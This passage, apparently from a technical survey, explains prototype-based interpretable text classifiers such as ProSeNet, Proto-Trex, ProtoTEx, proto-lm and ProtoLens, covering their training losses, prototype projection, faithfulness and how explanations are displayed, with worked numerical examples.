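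A reader would naturally judge whether a sentiment trajectory is mostly high or mostly low, which is roughly what averaging does. On IMDB, the average was right for 60.2 percent of reviews and ProtoryNet for 91.4 percent. Even if the average was also wrong on the 8.6 percent that ProtoryNet got wrong, the two would agree on at most 60.2 + 8.6 = 68.8 percent of reviews. A reader who used this averaging rule would therefore mispredict the model's output for at least 31.2 percent of reviews.

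ProSeNet and ProtoryNet are opaque at different steps. ProSeNet compresses a whole review into one vector that nobody can read, but it then computes each class score by adding up prototype contributions that readers can see. If a prototype contributes 1.45 to "negative", removing it lowers that score by exactly 1.45. ProtoryNet shows which prototype represents each sentence, but its LSTM can combine the prototypes in any way it has learned. The effect of "I love this place" may depend on the sentences before and after it, so its contribution can't be described by a single number.

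The prototypes show what information enters the LSTM, and the sentiment scores are a helpful summary, but the model never uses those scores to make its prediction. Hong and colleagues therefore claim too much when they argue that people can follow the model's reasoning as long as they understand the prototypes.

### Later models for segments and events

Ni and colleagues kept ProSeNet's open addition and gave up the recurrent encoder. Their model, SCNpro, uses a convolutional network, which slides a window of fixed width along the text and produces an embedding at each position. With windows of three to five words, each prototype is a short phrase. The model compares a prototype with every window, keeps the highest similarity and multiplies it by a class weight. One negative restaurant review has this explanation:

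| Phrase in the review | Prototype | Similarity | Class weight (negative) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is terrible ." | "absolutely terrible ." | 0.99 | 1.53 | 1.51 |
| "very disappointed ." | "is the worst" | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.29 |
| "was nice but the" | "good. but the" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The reader can see both where the evidence is and how much it counts, which neither ProSeNet nor ProtoryNet offers. The third phrase is a nice discovery, since SCNpro has learned that praise followed by "but" is a bad sign. The tradeoff is that SCNpro records only whether a phrase occurs, not where or how often, so it can't follow a change of tone across several sentences.

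The class weights can also be misread. SCNpro has non-negative weights but no L1 penalty, and its prototype "service was great" has a weight of 0.76 for "positive" and 0.27 for "negative". Only the difference of 0.49 affects the prediction.

Fixed windows can't connect words that are far apart. *Learning to Select Prototypical Parts for Interpretable Sequential Data Modeling* (Zhang, Gao and Ma, 2022) describes a model that selects which words to group, even if other words separate them. Each of several selectors marks every word as in or out. The model encodes each selection separately and sums the resulting vectors using non-negative weights. For a three-star restaurant review, one selection pointed to three stars with a weight of 0.83 and another to five stars with a weight of 0.16.

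Because the model encodes each selection without the discarded words, those words can't affect the selection's vector. They can still affect its weight, which comes from a separate network that processes the entire sequence. The model also moves away from classification by comparison, since it stores no reference cases. To explain a selector, Zhang and colleagues show similar cases, which are parts of training examples that the same selector chose, but the model doesn't use these examples when it classifies a new input.

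Work on event sequences has used prototypes to improve predictions as well as explain them. Patients with few hospital visits have records that contain too little information for a reliable prediction, so *Predict and Interpret Health Risk using EHR through Typical Patients* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines information from the patient with information from prototypes of typical patients. This could help most when a patient's own history is short, but the prediction then rests partly on other people's histories.

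Business software produces event sequences too, such as the payment, packaging and delivery of an order. *EHHN* (2026) predicts the next activity in such a process with a network that represents the links between events and the objects they involve. The network also has a shared memory of learned prototypes, with eight for an order-handling log. The paper plots how strongly each prototype is activated and concludes that the prototypes represent recognisable patterns of work. These plots can show when a prototype is in use, but an actual order history would give the reader more to compare.

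## Prototype layers on pretrained transformer encoders

Transformers replaced recurrent networks as the usual encoders for text partly because a developer can download one pretrained on a large body of general text and adapt it to a task with a modest number of labelled examples. The best-known pretrained encoder is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Turning BERT into a prototype classifier requires replacing only the last part of the network.

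### Replacing the classification head

BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a vector for each one. To classify the text, developers usually take the vector of a special marker at its start and pass it to a classification head, a small network that turns the vector into class scores.

The base version of BERT represents a text as a vector of 768 numbers, and nobody can say what most of them stand for. The simplest classification head gives each number one weight per class, so two classes need 1,536 weights. A layer of ten prototypes instead compares the vector with ten prototype vectors of the same length and passes on only the ten similarities, so the final layer needs 20 class weights. The prototypes themselves contain 7,680 numbers, so the new model has more parameters, but each class score is a sum of ten contributions that a person can inspect.

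That only works if nothing bypasses the prototypes, so Das and colleagues removed the bias from their transformer model, ProtoTEx. The bias is a constant that an ordinary head adds to each class score.

### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

A developer can freeze the encoder and train only the prototypes and class weights, or fine-tune all three. Freezing saves computation because the encoder processes each training text only once. It also keeps projection exact, since the embedding of a training sentence never changes. But if positive and negative reviews are mixed together in a frozen encoder's embedding space, training can't move them apart.

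Fine-tuning can adapt the encoder to the task, but it reopens the faithfulness gap after each projection. Joint training also makes the prototypes harder to judge, because a good encoder could make almost any prototypes work. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026), a paper on medical images, points out that nobody can then separate the quality of the prototypes from the encoder's adaptation to the task.

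Joint training can fail if the encoder changes too quickly. Cirrincione and Kumar (2026), in *Collapse-Free Prototype Readout Layer for Transformer Encoders*, report that when the encoder and the prototypes had the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, the prototypes collapsed onto each other within a few epochs. They recommend giving the encoder between a hundredth and a tenth of the prototypes' rate. However, their text experiments used a frozen BERT, so they do not test this advice for full fine-tuning.

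### Proto-Trex and its four losses

*Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues, 2021) presents Proto-Trex, a model that keeps the encoder frozen. It has ten prototypes, five for each class in the paper's two-class tasks, and measures similarity with either cosine similarity or negative Euclidean distance.

Besides cross-entropy and an L1 penalty on the class weights, the training objective has four losses that control where the prototypes lie. The published formulas contain mistakes, although the code is correct, according to Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023), in *This Reads Like That*. The intended losses are averages of these terms:

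- Cluster loss, based on ProtoPNet's: −max sim(e, pⱼ), over the prototypes of the example's own class.
- Separation loss, also based on ProtoPNet's: max sim(e, pⱼ), over the prototypes of other classes.
- Distribution loss: −max sim(e, pⱼ), over the training examples. It has the same purpose as the evidence loss.
- Diversity loss: max sim(pⱼ, pₖ), over the other prototypes. It pushes each prototype away from its nearest neighbour, which helps the prototypes of one class to represent different aspects of it.

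Suppose a positive review has similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 to two positive prototypes, and 0.7 and 0.4 to two negative ones. The review adds −0.9 to the cluster loss and 0.7 to the separation loss. Training can reduce the total by moving the first positive prototype closer to the review and the first negative one further away. The other two prototypes don't affect either loss for this review.

Fanconi and colleagues used these losses in their model and retrained it with each loss removed in turn. Accuracy on film reviews stayed within one percentage point of the full model's 82.5 percent, so accuracy is a poor measure of how well the losses arrange the prototypes. They think the distribution loss is unnecessary. The code looks for each prototype's nearest example only within the current batch, a small sample of the training data, so it requires every prototype to be close to an example in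 every batch.

After this training, Proto-Trex projects its prototypes and then retrains the final layer to suit their new positions. The loss of accuracy from projection varies widely. With SBERT, a version of BERT adapted to produce sentence embeddings, accuracy on Yelp reviews fell from 94.1 to 93.6 percent. With the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, accuracy on film reviews fell from 73.6 to 63.5 percent. A plausible reason for the loss is that the best positions for only ten prototypes may be far from any real sentence, and a frozen encoder can't move the sentences closer.

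Proto-Trex also has a word-level version, which shows nearest matches without projecting the prototypes, and it lets users replace prototypes they dislike.

The sentence-level model gives this explanation for the review "I really like the good food and kind service here":

| Prototype (shortened) | Similarity | Class weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Great hidden gem in the middle of Mandalay" | 0.52 | 8.07 | 4.20 |
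| "Service was great and food was awesome" | 0.84 | 3.04 | 2.55 |
| "I found this place very inviting and welcoming" | 0.90 | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| "This place is really high quality" | 0.79 | 1.16 | 0.92 |

The prototype that contributes the most mentions neither food nor service and is the least similar of the four. Cosine similarity does not fall as steeply as ProSeNet's exponential similarity, so a large class weight can make a loose match dominate the prediction.

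Unlike in ProSeNet, a prototype in Proto-Trex can lower the score of its own class even when class weights are non-negative. This is because Proto-Trex uses either cosine similarity, which can be negative, or negated distance, which is never positive.

### Weighted similarity for general-purpose embeddings

A general-purpose sentence embedding contains information about subject matter, style and sentiment, and ordinary cosine similarity weights every coordinate equally. In sentiment classification, two reviews of sushi restaurants may therefore look similar because both are about sushi, even if one is positive and the other is negative.

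Fine-tuning can teach an encoder to ignore the sushi, but a frozen encoder needs another solution. Fanconi and colleagues give each coordinate i a learned weight wᵢ, which can't be negative:

sim(u, v) = Σ wᵢuᵢvᵢ / (√(Σ wᵢuᵢ²) · √(Σ wᵢvᵢ²)),

where u is the embedding of the input and v is the prototype. If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary cosine similarity. A weight of zero removes a coordinate from the comparison.

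For example, embeddings could have two coordinates, one for sentiment and one for how much the text is about sushi. A complaint about sushi lies at (−1, 3). One prototype is praise for sushi at (1, 3), and the other is a complaint about parking at (−1, 0).

| Prototype | Ordinary cosine | Weighted cosine, w = (1, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for sushi | 0.80 | −0.83 |
| Complaint about parking | 0.32 | 0.96 |

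Ordinary cosine similarity matches the complaint to praise, whereas the weighted version matches it to another complaint.

In real embeddings, information about sentiment is usually spread over many coordinates that also carry other information. The weights can rescale each coordinate but cannot mix coordinates to isolate sentiment. Even so, weighting improved accuracy in 13 of the 16 combinations of encoder, dataset and similarity measure that Fanconi and colleagues tested. The largest gain was for BERT on AG News, a set of news articles, where accuracy rose from 78.7 to 86.1 percent. An ordinary head on the same frozen encoder reached 90.3 percent, so the weights closed almost two thirds of the gap. With the MPNet encoder, weighting lowered accuracy on film reviews from 81.1 to 79.6 percent.

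The model starts projecting its prototypes onto real sentences halfway through training and repeats this every five epochs. In the last three epochs, the prototypes stay fixed on those sentences and only the final layer trains. Because the encoder is also frozen, the faithfulness gap is zero.

### ProtoTEx and classes without features of their own

Some classes have no distinctive features. Das and colleagues trained ProtoTEx to detect propaganda in sentences from news articles. Propaganda has recognisable signs, such as loaded language, but the other sentences share only the lack of those signs. No example is typical of them the way a complaint about slow service is typical of negative reviews.

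ProtoTEx represents this "background" class with a single negative prototype and uses the other 19 prototypes for propaganda. Without the negative prototype, the model could recognise a harmless sentence only by its distance from all the propaganda prototypes. Fine-tuning can gather harmless sentences on many subjects around this prototype. A frozen encoder could not do this, so a negative prototype suits ProtoTEx better than it would suit Proto-Trex.

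Training alternates between two stages, which Das and colleagues call interleaved training:

1. **Moving the prototypes.** The encoder stays fixed while the prototypes train on the evidence loss.
2. **Moving the examples.** The prototypes stay fixed while the encoder and the final layer train on cross-entropy and the clustering loss.

Both stages alternate between propaganda and harmless sentences. When computing the evidence and clustering losses, the algorithm sets distances to prototypes of the other class to infinity, so they are never the nearest.

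The classification loss moves prototypes only indirectly, by changing the encoder, and the prototypes then follow the embeddings of the examples. This makes it harder for a prototype to end up at a point that improves accuracy but has no text nearby. However, the evidence loss does not prevent several prototypes from following the same example.

Das and colleagues listed the five nearest training examples for each of the 20 prototypes. Only 17 different examples appeared among these 100 entries, so most prototypes would have had nearly the same explanation.

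Their remedy was instance normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a set of numbers and divides by the standard deviation. Distances of 101, 102 and 103 and distances of 1, 2 and 3 both become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so only relative distances matter. With normalisation, the 100 places contained 88 different examples, and almost every one was near only one prototype. Macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives both classes equal weight, also rose from 0.69 to 0.75. The drawback is that a prototype's contribution now also depends on the other distances in the set.

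A simpler version without the negative prototype or interleaved training had a macro-F1 of 0.62. Das and colleagues attribute the improvement to the negative prototype, but the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

ProtoTEx's final layer receives distances rather than similarities, as in the original image model, so negative weights indicate strong links. ProtoTEx displays the training examples nearest to the most influential prototypes, but doesn't project the prototypes themselves. The negative prototype was always the closest one for harmless sentences, so this part of the explanation is the same for all of them, whatever their topic.

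### proto-lm: attention over tokens

To indicate which words mattered, *Proto-lm*, by Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023), adds an attention layer between the encoder and the prototypes. For each token t, with vector hₜ, it calculates

αₜ = softmax(tanh(Ahₜ + b) · w), and S = Σ αₜhₜ,

where A, b and w are learned. The softmax makes the attention weights αₜ sum to one, so S is a weighted average of the token vectors. If "delightful" has a weight of 0.6, it supplies 60 percent of the average, and the display can highlight it. The highlight is only a rough guide, because token vectors depend on context.

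The prototype layer computes the similarity between S and each prototype by inverting their Euclidean distance. Every class has the same number of prototypes. Each prototype's class weights start at 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the others, and training can raise or lower them.

The whole network trains together, using cross-entropy and two losses:

- Cohesion loss: the average squared distance from a text to the K *furthest* prototypes of its own class, which training reduces.
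- Separation loss: the average squared distance to the K *nearest* prototypes of other classes, which training increases.

If a text's squared distances to its class's three prototypes are 1, 4 and 9, and K is 2, the cohesion loss is (4 + 9) / 2 = 6.5. Proto-Trex's cluster loss would use only the distance to the nearest prototype. Xie and colleagues argue that their approach produces more varied prototypes, because Proto-Trex tends to draw a single prototype towards a specific example. But pulling even the furthest prototypes towards every text in a class should make them more alike. This is consistent with their own experiment with 1,000 prototypes, where the share that matched a unique training example was highest when K was 1 and fell considerably as K increased, while accuracy rose slightly.

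Accuracy also increased with the number of prototypes, up to about 1,000 for an encoder with 1,024-dimensional embeddings. With that many, the prototype layer barely compresses the embedding, and few people would read all the prototypes. Users can still look at the few most similar to an input, but they can no longer check the whole model in advance.

On IMDb film reviews, accuracy was highest when cross-entropy made up 30 percent of the total loss. Increasing its share lowered accuracy and made the prototypes less relevant to the input.

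To display a prototype, proto-lm finds the nearest training text of the same class. Xie and colleagues call this projection, but it does not change the prototype's vector. Xie and both colleagues later wrote a 2025 paper with Koulogeorge arguing that current prototype language models are not faithful.

### ProtoPatient: attention for each diagnosis

Hospital admission notes present a different problem, because a patient can have many conditions at once. Patients in van Aken and colleagues' data had an average of 11 diagnoses, out of 1,266 possible ones. A single vector for a patient with diabetes, pneumonia and a broken hip would lie between the prototypes for those three conditions and not close to any of them.

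Their model, ProtoPatient, therefore creates a separate vector for each diagnosis. Each diagnosis c has a learned attention vector w꜀ and one prototype p꜀. For a note with token vectors hₜ, the model calculates

αₜ = softmax(hₜ · w꜀), v꜀ = Σ αₜhₜ, and score = σ(−‖v꜀ − p꜀‖),

where σ is the sigmoid function. The pneumonia vector can draw on words about coughing and the diabetes vector on words about blood sugar. There are no class weights, because each diagnosis depends only on the distance to its own prototype.

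A distance is never negative, so this score can't exceed 0.5. It can still rank patients by risk, but readers shouldn't take it as the probability of having the disease.

Van Aken and colleagues started each attention vector at the average embedding of five to ten words characteristic of the diagnosis, because randomly initialized vectors would select irrelevant words at first. This initialization especially helped with diagnoses that had fewer than ten training examples. They also reduced the vectors from 768 to 256 dimensions, which limited the memory needed for 1,266 attention vectors and prototypes and improved the ranking of patients. They fine-tuned the encoder, a version of BERT trained on medical papers, at a low learning rate.

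In one example, the new patient is a pedestrian struck by a bicycle. The display places "loss of consciousness for 6 minutes" and "coma score 9" alongside similar phrases from an earlier patient, who was struck by a vehicle and had a coma score of 10. The model compared a weighted average of the new patient's note with a prototype, and the earlier patient is the training case nearest to that prototype. The format is helpful for a doctor, but it wrongly suggests that the model matched the phrases one by one.

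### GAProtoNet: graph attention over prototypes

The prototype layers described so far pass on a distance or similarity for each prototype. Wen, Tan and Weber (2024), in *GAProtoNet*, suspected that this discards useful information, so their output layer receives a blend of the prototype vectors themselves. They treat the input and the prototypes as points in a graph and use attention to decide which prototypes to connect to the input. The model has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different learned parameters:

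1. Each head multiplies the input's embedding by one matrix to produce a query q, and multiplies every prototype by another to produce keys kⱼ.
2. It calculates an attention score for each prototype, aⱼ = σ(q · kⱼ / d), where d is the length of a key.
3. It connects the input to the prototypes whose scores exceed a threshold and ignores the rest.
4. It rescales the remaining scores to sum to one and uses them to average the keys.
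5. The output layer receives the averages from all the heads, joined end to end.

If three prototypes have scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the third drops out. The other two get weights of 0.8 / 1.4 = 0.57 and 0.6 / 1.4 = 0.43. ProtoAttend uses a similar calculation, but its candidates are training examples rather than learned prototypes.

Two losses position the prototypes. The proximity loss is the same as the evidence loss. The diversity loss keeps falling as the average distance between prototypes grows, whereas ProSeNet's diversity penalty stops falling once prototypes are a set distance apart. In tests with 10 to 40 prototypes, accuracy was highest with 20. Above 20, a growing share of prototypes had the same nearest training text as another prototype.

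The attention weights show how much of each prototype enters the blend, but not which class the prototype favours. For a positive review of a cheap, crowded diner, four heads activated 11 of the 20 prototypes. One head selected mainly complaints about long waits, such as "An hour later we left." The review mentions waiting, so the match is reasonable, but the explanation doesn't show whether these complaints counted against the positive label. If the output layer is linear, one could calculate each prototype's effect on each class, which would be more informative than the attention weights alone.

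### Comparison of the designs

| Model | Encoder | Similarity measure | Class weights | Projection | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-Trex (sentence level) | Frozen | Cosine, or minus Euclidean distance | Non-negative | Yes | The training text at the prototype's position |
| Fanconi and colleagues | Frozen | Weighted cosine | Non-negative | Yes | The training sentence at the prototype's position, with key words marked |
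| ProtoTEx | Fine-tuned | Normalised squared distance | Either sign | No | Training examples nearest to the prototypes |
| proto-lm | Fine-tuned | Inverted Euclidean distance | Either sign | No | Nearest training text of the same class, with attention highlights |
| ProtoPatient | Fine-tuned | Sigmoid of minus Euclidean distance | None | No | Nearest training patients, with attention highlights |
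| GAProtoNet | Fine-tuned | Sigmoid of a scaled dot product, per head | None | No | Nearest training text, with attention scores |

Only the two designs with frozen encoders project their prototypes. They lose some accuracy, but the text they show for each prototype corresponds exactly to the vector used in the calculation. The fine-tuned models show a text whose encoding is only near the prototype, so how faithful the explanation is depends on how close training brought the two. A developer could still use projection with a fine-tuned model by freezing the encoder near the end of training, projecting the prototypes and retraining the final layer.

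### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Later designs mostly change how prototypes combine with the text or with each other. *ProtoSiTex* (Nareti, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) classifies reviews that can have several labels, such as one that praises the view and criticises the staff. Each prototype is an attention query that gathers information from parts of sentences, and a feed-forward network (several layers of weighted sums with non-linear steps between them) converts the result into labels. This network replaces the single class weight, so there is no simple product of similarity and weight to show.

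ProtoSiTex also displays prototypes differently, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarise the training excerpts nearest to each one. A summary is easier to read than a list of excerpts, but producing it adds another step that could introduce errors. Nareti and colleagues call their model "semi-interpretable", which is fair given how much processing occurs between the prototypes and the labels.

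*MD-ProTector* (2026), which detects text written by language models, simplifies the last step. It has several prototypes for each class and scores a class by the most similar one. If the best match is 0.8 for "machine" and 0.6 for "human", the model answers "machine" by a margin of 0.2, and the explanation needs only those two prototypes. Using a weighted average instead, which makes the explanation longer, made almost no difference on two benchmarks but raised average recall (the mean share of each class that the model identifies correctly) from 86.0 to 88.5 percent on a third.

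Cirrincione and Kumar replace every token's vector with a weighted average of the prototypes nearest to it. One version instead adds this average to the original vector, so information can reach the classifier without passing through the prototypes. They also claim a mathematical guarantee against prototype collapse, based on a loss term that measures how widely the prototypes are spread. The argument is doubtful because training minimises the loss, and for fixed assignments of tokens to prototypes, this term is smallest when the prototypes coincide.

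*Learning to Explain* (2025) leaves the large language model unchanged and trains a surrogate, a prototype classifier called ProtoSurE, to reproduce its labels. For one hotel review, ProtoSurE matched sentences to prototypes about the room, staff, location and breakfast, and gave the positive label a probability of 68.4 percent. This approach could be useful when a developer can't modify the language model. However, the prototypes' contributions add up to the surrogate's score, and the language model may have reached the same label for different reasons.

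## Which piece of text represents a prototype

ProtoPNet uses patches of photographs as prototypes, but text has no obvious equivalent. A text model can show a whole training document, one sentence, a span of a few words, or a handful of words from different places. Shorter pieces are quicker to read but may leave out words that affected the match.

The vectors for a piece of text also depend on whether the model cuts the text before or after encoding it. If the encoder receives only the words "really slow", their vectors can't contain information about any other words. But when the model encodes "the service wasn't really slow" first and then selects those two words, their vectors may also reflect the "wasn't".

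### Whole documents and sentences

Xie and colleagues show a whole training text in proto-lm, which leaves nothing out but can be long. The hotel reviews that Nareti and colleagues collected average 121 words, so an explanation with three of them would exceed 360 words.

ProtoryNet shows single sentences, which are much easier to compare than whole documents, but one sentence can contain opposite opinions. *ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a film review that calls the visuals stunning and the plot too predictable. A sentence-level prototype might capture only the overall opinion.

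### Shortening prototypes with beam search

ProSeNet, by Ming and colleagues, compares whole sequences but can remove unimportant parts of a prototype. Its candidate prototypes include both complete training sequences and shortened versions with some events (words, in a review) deleted. Fanconi and colleagues point out that recurrent networks make it difficult to project a prototype onto only the relevant part of a sequence.

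A 20-word review has 2²⁰ possible subsequences, or about a million, so testing them all would take too long. Beam search tests only the most promising ones:

1. Find the three training sequences nearest to the prototype.
2. Produce every version of them that lacks one event.
3. Encode each version and keep the three nearest to the prototype.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with these three.
5. Take the nearest version found as the prototype's text, and its embedding as the prototype's new vector.

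If the three starting reviews have 20 words each, the first round tests 60 versions and the whole search tests at most 3 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 630. The search can miss the best answer, for example when deleting two words together would help but deleting either alone would not.

One prototype is a restaurant review that praises the food, the decor and the salmon but calls the restaurant "a little pricey". The shortened version keeps "excellent food", "nice" and "was amazing", and drops the remark about the price. The display shows the full review with the kept words in capitals. The prototype's vector is computed from the kept words alone, so the complaint does not affect later comparisons. If the words were highlighted but not re-encoded, the complaint could still affect them.

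Shortening reduced the average prototype from 20.1 to 15.1 words for Yelp reviews and from 274.5 to 130.7 amino acids for proteins. Accuracy did not change significantly. The protein result is impressive, but cutting five words from a review makes little difference to a reader. The search shortens only the prototypes, so users still have to work out which part of a new review matches the prototype.

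### Comparing small groups of words

In the word-level version of Proto-Trex, Friedrich and colleagues compare small groups of words with prototypes of the same length, four tokens in their examples. A 40-token text, the longest they kept, contains 91,390 possible groups of four, so they tried two ways to reduce that number.

The first is a sliding window, which considers only neighbouring words and reduces the number of groups to 37. The window can also skip words at regular intervals to cover a longer stretch of text, but the pattern of skips stays fixed. The second is an extra attention layer that selects eight tokens, twice the length of a prototype, from anywhere in the text. The model then compares every group of four among those eight, for a total of 8! / (4! × 4!) = 70 groups.

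The sliding window worked better than the more flexible attention layer. On Yelp reviews, accuracy with BERT was 92.1 percent for the window and 89.7 percent for attention, and the window also did better with the two other encoders. Attention tended to select punctuation and common words such as "the". Friedrich and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the vectors of these tokens depend especially strongly on context. A full stop's vector may therefore contain useful information about the whole sentence, but a reader who is shown only the full stop can't see that information.

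The sliding window has a milder version of this problem. It selects words after the encoder has processed the whole text, so their vectors also contain information from outside the window. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that this information is hard to display.

They also found that they couldn't project word-level prototypes. Projection can reduce accuracy, and this was a particular problem for word vectors, which depend heavily on context. This is probably because the same four words have different vectors in every review, so projecting a prototype onto one occurrence would tie it to the peculiarities of that review. The word-level model therefore shows the nearest group of words without projection. Users have less to read than with a whole sentence, but the faithfulness gap remains.

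### Highlighting words by deleting them

Fanconi and colleagues take a different approach. Their model compares whole sentences, and a separate procedure then finds the words that mattered most to the similarity:

1. Delete each word of the input in turn and recalculate its similarity to the prototypes that most affected the prediction.
2. Permanently remove the word whose deletion lowers the similarity most.
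3. Repeat until ten words are gone, and record the total fall in similarity.
4. Highlight the smallest set of removed words that accounts for at least 75 percent of that fall.

The same procedure highlights words in a prototype by measuring the prototype's similarity to the input as words are deleted. For example, suppose the similarity starts at 0.90, falls to 0.60 after one deletion and 0.45 after two, and ends at 0.30 after ten. The first two deletions account for 0.45 of the total fall of 0.60, or exactly 75 percent, so the display would highlight those two words.

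Highlighting is especially useful when one prototype explains several predictions. In the paper's examples, a film that puts viewers to sleep and a film with a clumsy last scene both match a review beginning "Plodding, poorly written, murky and weakly acted". The two explanations would otherwise show the same sentence, but highlighting can make different words in it stand out for each film.

The procedure is slow, since a 20-word sentence requires 20 + 19 + … + 11 = 155 passes through the encoder. It also assumes that deleting ten words is enough to remove all the similarity, which seems more reasonable for short sentences than for long ones. It can also miss repeated evidence. If a review contains both "awful" and "terrible", deleting either one may barely lower the similarity because the other remains, so the procedure may remove less important words first. Choosing words by deletion should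 also help the highlights score well in tests that delete words.

### Cutting the text before encoding it

ProtoSiTex splits sentences at punctuation such as commas and semicolons, then encodes each part and matches it to its closest prototype. Users see the part alongside similar training excerpts and a machine-written summary of those excerpts.

ProtoSiTex's results depend on where people put commas. One hotel guest praised a spacious room and its view of a valley and waterfalls without using any commas. ProtoSiTex labelled the review as being about the room but not the location. Nareti and colleagues attribute the error to overlap between the prototypes. The lack of commas probably contributed, because it left both remarks in a single part with a single closest prototype.

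ProtoLens instead looks for a separate span of text for each prototype:

1. Divide the text into short groups of consecutive words. Groups of five gave the highest accuracy.
2. Encode each group and compute its cosine similarity to the prototype, which produces a series of similarities along the text.
3. Feed this series into a small network that proposes several bell curves, each with a centre μ, a width σ and a weight.
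4. Choose the curve with the highest weight, and take the text from μ − σ to μ + σ as the span.
5. Encode the span by itself and compute its cosine similarity to the prototype.
6. Use the similarities to all the prototypes in a logistic regression.

If the centre is 12 and the width is 2, the span covers groups 10 to 14. If the groups are overlapping sets of five words, the span covers words 10 to 18.

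The published formulas for step 3 treat the centre of each curve as a position in the text, but the loss that fits the curves evaluates them at the similarities, which lie between −1 and 1. Fitting the curves this way may not place the centre where the similarity is highest, so the span may not be the best match in the text. The span is still the text that the model encodes and compares in step 5.

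The edges of the span also differ between versions. Wei and Zhu (2024), in *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning*, describe gradual edges, where the text at position x counts with a strength of

min(max((R + σ − |μ − x|) / R, 0), 1).

With σ = 2 and R = 4, text within two positions of the centre counts fully, text four positions away counts half, and text six or more positions away doesn't count. Gradual edges let training adjust the span smoothly, but the text that affects the prediction then has no exact beginning or end to show. The 2025 version describes a span with sharp edges.

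### How ProtoLens connects prototypes to training text

Wei and Zhu use a gentler alternative to projection, which they call prototype alignment. They first group all the training sentences into clusters by their embeddings and keep the 50 sentences nearest to the centre of each cluster as candidates. During training, they find the three candidates nearest to each prototype, average their embeddings, and move the prototype towards that average:

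p′ = ω(p + τu) + (1 − ω)c, with ω = sigmoid(γ(d − τ)).

Here p is the prototype, c is the average, d is the distance between them, and u is the direction from p to c. The setting τ limits how far the prototype moves, and γ controls how sharply the rule switches between its two cases. If τ is 1 and γ is large, a prototype 5 units from the average moves about 1 unit towards it, while a prototype 0.5 units away moves almost all the way. Limiting the move avoids the sudden jumps that projection can cause.

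Because the target is an average, even a perfectly aligned prototype usually has a faithfulness gap with each of the three sentences that users see. Leaving out alignment lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points on five review datasets, so alignment helps classification, but this result doesn't show how well the sentences describe the prototypes.

For a positive review of a crime comedy, ProtoLens displays three spans, each with three aligned sentences. The table shows one sentence for each, and the last column multiplies the similarity by the weight:

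| Span in the review | Aligned training sentence | Similarity | Weight for "positive" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "highly entertaining flick" | "This is a very entertaining film with lots of comedy…" | 0.708 | 0.985 | 0.70 |
| "crime comedy that's often very funny" | "This film had some very funny moments." | 0.549 | 0.247 | 0.14 |
| "some great actors playing these characters" | "Some very good character actors in this fine film." | 0.730 | 0.931 | 0.68 |

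This is one of the clearest explanations these models produce. Each row is about a recognisable subject, and users can see both sides of the comparison. The products may not be the exact amounts added to the score, because the model rescales all the similarities together before the logistic regression.

### Comparing the units

| Model | Unit | How the model finds it | What users see | What is lost |
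|---|---|---|---|---|
| proto-lm | Whole document | Nearest training text of the same class | The full text, shaded by attention | Which part caused the match |
| ProtoryNet | Sentence | Splits the text at the ends of sentences | One prototype for each sentence | Differences of opinion within a sentence |
| ProSeNet | Shortened sequence | Beam search | A training text with the kept words in capitals | Which part of the input matched |
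| Fanconi and colleagues | Sentence with highlighted words | Projection, then repeated deletion | Marked words in both sentences | The influence of unmarked words |
| Proto-Trex (word level) | Four tokens | Sliding window or attention, after encoding | The nearest four tokens in a training text | Context contained in the token vectors |
| ProtoSiTex | Part of a sentence | Splits at punctuation, before encoding | Similar excerpts and a summary | Connections between parts |
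| ProtoLens | Span | Predicted centre and width, then encoding | The span and three training sentences | Context outside the span |

Cutting the text before encoding it makes the explanation more faithful, because the classifier compares only the words it displays. But it also loses context. If someone wrote "I can't call this a highly entertaining flick", and ProtoLens selected only the last three words, it would treat them as praise. Users could spot this mistake by reading the full review. A model that selects words after encoding the text can take the "can't" into account, but the words it selects may then seem to contradict its prediction.

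### Similarities and class weights

Some displays show only how similar each prototype is to the input, while others also show its class weight. Similarity alone is easier to understand but can mislead readers about which prototypes mattered. In the crime comedy example, the similarity for humour is more than three quarters of that for entertainment (0.549 against 0.708), but once each is multiplied by its class weight, the result for humour is only about a fifth as large.

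ProtoLens shows the weights but displays the most similar prototypes. The humour prototype is one of the three shown despite its low weight, and a prototype with a lower similarity but a larger contribution could be missing. It seems better to select prototypes by contribution and show both numbers, as Proto-Trex does.

### One example or several

A single training example is quick to read, but it has many features, and the reader can't tell which of them the prototype represents. Showing several neighbouring examples helps because the reader can see what they have in common.

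Comparing a prototype with its closest sequences works particularly well for proteins. Ming and colleagues show one prototype next to its closest protein sequences, several of which contain the same run of amino acids, ELFNLRFQLATGQL. Similar reviews rarely repeat the same words, so readers have to guess what they have in common. One ProSeNet prototype and its neighbours all praise a café in short phrases with exclamation marks. Ming and colleagues conclude that the model has found a typical way of expressing approval. They may be right, but the neighbours also mention friendly staff and good food, and the exclamation marks might have had little effect.

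Showing several neighbours also makes the explanation longer. With three prototypes and three sentences for each, people who use ProtoLens have to read nine training sentences in addition to the review.

### Topic, tone or length

Even when neighbouring training sentences are shown, the reason for a match can remain unclear. In a negative review of a disaster film, ProtoLens selected the span "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" and matched it, with a similarity of 0.676, to a prototype whose weight for "positive" was −0.809. One of the training sentences aligned with that prototype was "I had to force myself to sit through it."

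The two pieces of text could be similar for at least three reasons:

- **Topic:** both are about how much of a film someone watched.
- **Tone:** both could express frustration.
- **Length:** the span has eight words and the sentence has nine.

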